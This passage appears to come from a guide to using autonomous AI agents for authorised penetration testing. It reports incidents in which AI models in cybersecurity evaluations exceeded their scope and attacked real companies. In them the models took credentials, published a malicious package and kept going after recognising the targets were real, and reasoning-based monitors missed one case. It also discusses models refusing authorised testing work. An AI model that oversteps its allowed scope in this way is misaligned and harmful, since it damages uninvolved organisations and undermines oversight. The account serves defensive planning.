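The models in that study date from 2025, and developers report better results for newer systems. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites a 16- to 25-fold improvement in success rates for one research agent and a success rate of nearly 85 per cent for XBOW, a commercial agent, on its own benchmark. Both figures come from the agents' developers, and a high benchmark score does not show how an agent would compare with people on a live network. Amazon began selling a penetration-testing agent in March 2026.

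It can also be hard to tell why an agent has improved. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares an older, human-guided version of the testing system PentestGPT with a newer autonomous one. The versions differ in both model and design, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

For now, an agent seems best suited to frequent, narrow work, such as checking every new host for known faults or repeating last year's attacks after an update. Someone should reproduce each finding before staff change a running cluster, because acting on a false alarm could stop a training run needlessly.

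### Refusals during authorised tests

Many AI models refuse requests that look like hacking, even when the tester has permission. In the 2025 comparison, Claude Code and an agent called MAPTA refused the task and found nothing. ARTEMIS used some of the same models without any refusals, so the refusals seem to have depended on the wording of the request and the design of the agent. A safeguard that depends on wording can hamper authorized testers without reliably stopping attackers.

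Nanos and colleagues had more trouble in 2026 getting models to write working demonstrations of known flaws, which they wanted to show to providers. Anthropic's Fable model rejected their requests and passed them to Opus 4.8, which also refused. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol helped with planning and checking but eventually began to refuse. Two models with public weights, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, often refused as well. A third, DeepSeek V4, complied more often, but its demonstrations sometimes did not work. The testers wrote much of the code by hand.

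An owner who plans to use an agent for testing should try it on a harmless example first, and may need the developer's approval to use a version with fewer restrictions. Such a version is more useful to the testers but lacks one of the barriers that might stop it from attacking the wrong system.

### Keeping an agent within scope

Anthropic has documented what can happen without that barrier. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

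The models were doing exercises that required finding a hidden piece of text on another machine. According to their instructions, they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. The prompt also did not limit where the models could search.

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It continued after recognising that the company was real.
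- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

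The first review missed some transcripts. In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, and said it had widened the search to about 481 million transcripts without finding another case as serious. In July it had described the incidents mainly as operational failures, but it now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. This is still the company's own account of its models, but it has signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate.

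Anthropic's follow-up experiments show that instructions help but are not enough. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 continued much less often. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when they made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

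Unlike an instruction, a network rule that drops every packet to outside addresses works even if the agent misunderstands where it is or chooses not to comply. But network rules can't separate harmless requests from destructive ones when both go to a system the agent is allowed to reach. An agent with permission to test a storage server, for example, still needs an instruction not to delete anything, and preferably an account without delete permission.

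Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to block all internet access by default, except the connection to the model, and to confirm the block before every evaluation. Prompts should state the scope as an order, such as "do not access the internet", not as a claim that no access exists. A separate monitor should watch the agent's actions and network traffic and end any run that leaves the permitted scope.

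The monitor also needs independent evidence. Anthropic found that monitors which reviewed a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its new monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably in tests.

On a training cluster, the agent's machine should be able to reach only the test hosts and the service that runs its model. The operator has to set this limit on both the front-end and back-end networks. Before each run, a person should try to reach a forbidden address from the agent's machine, and cancel the run if the connection opens. A check like this would probably have exposed the open internet connection before any of Anthropic's models used it.
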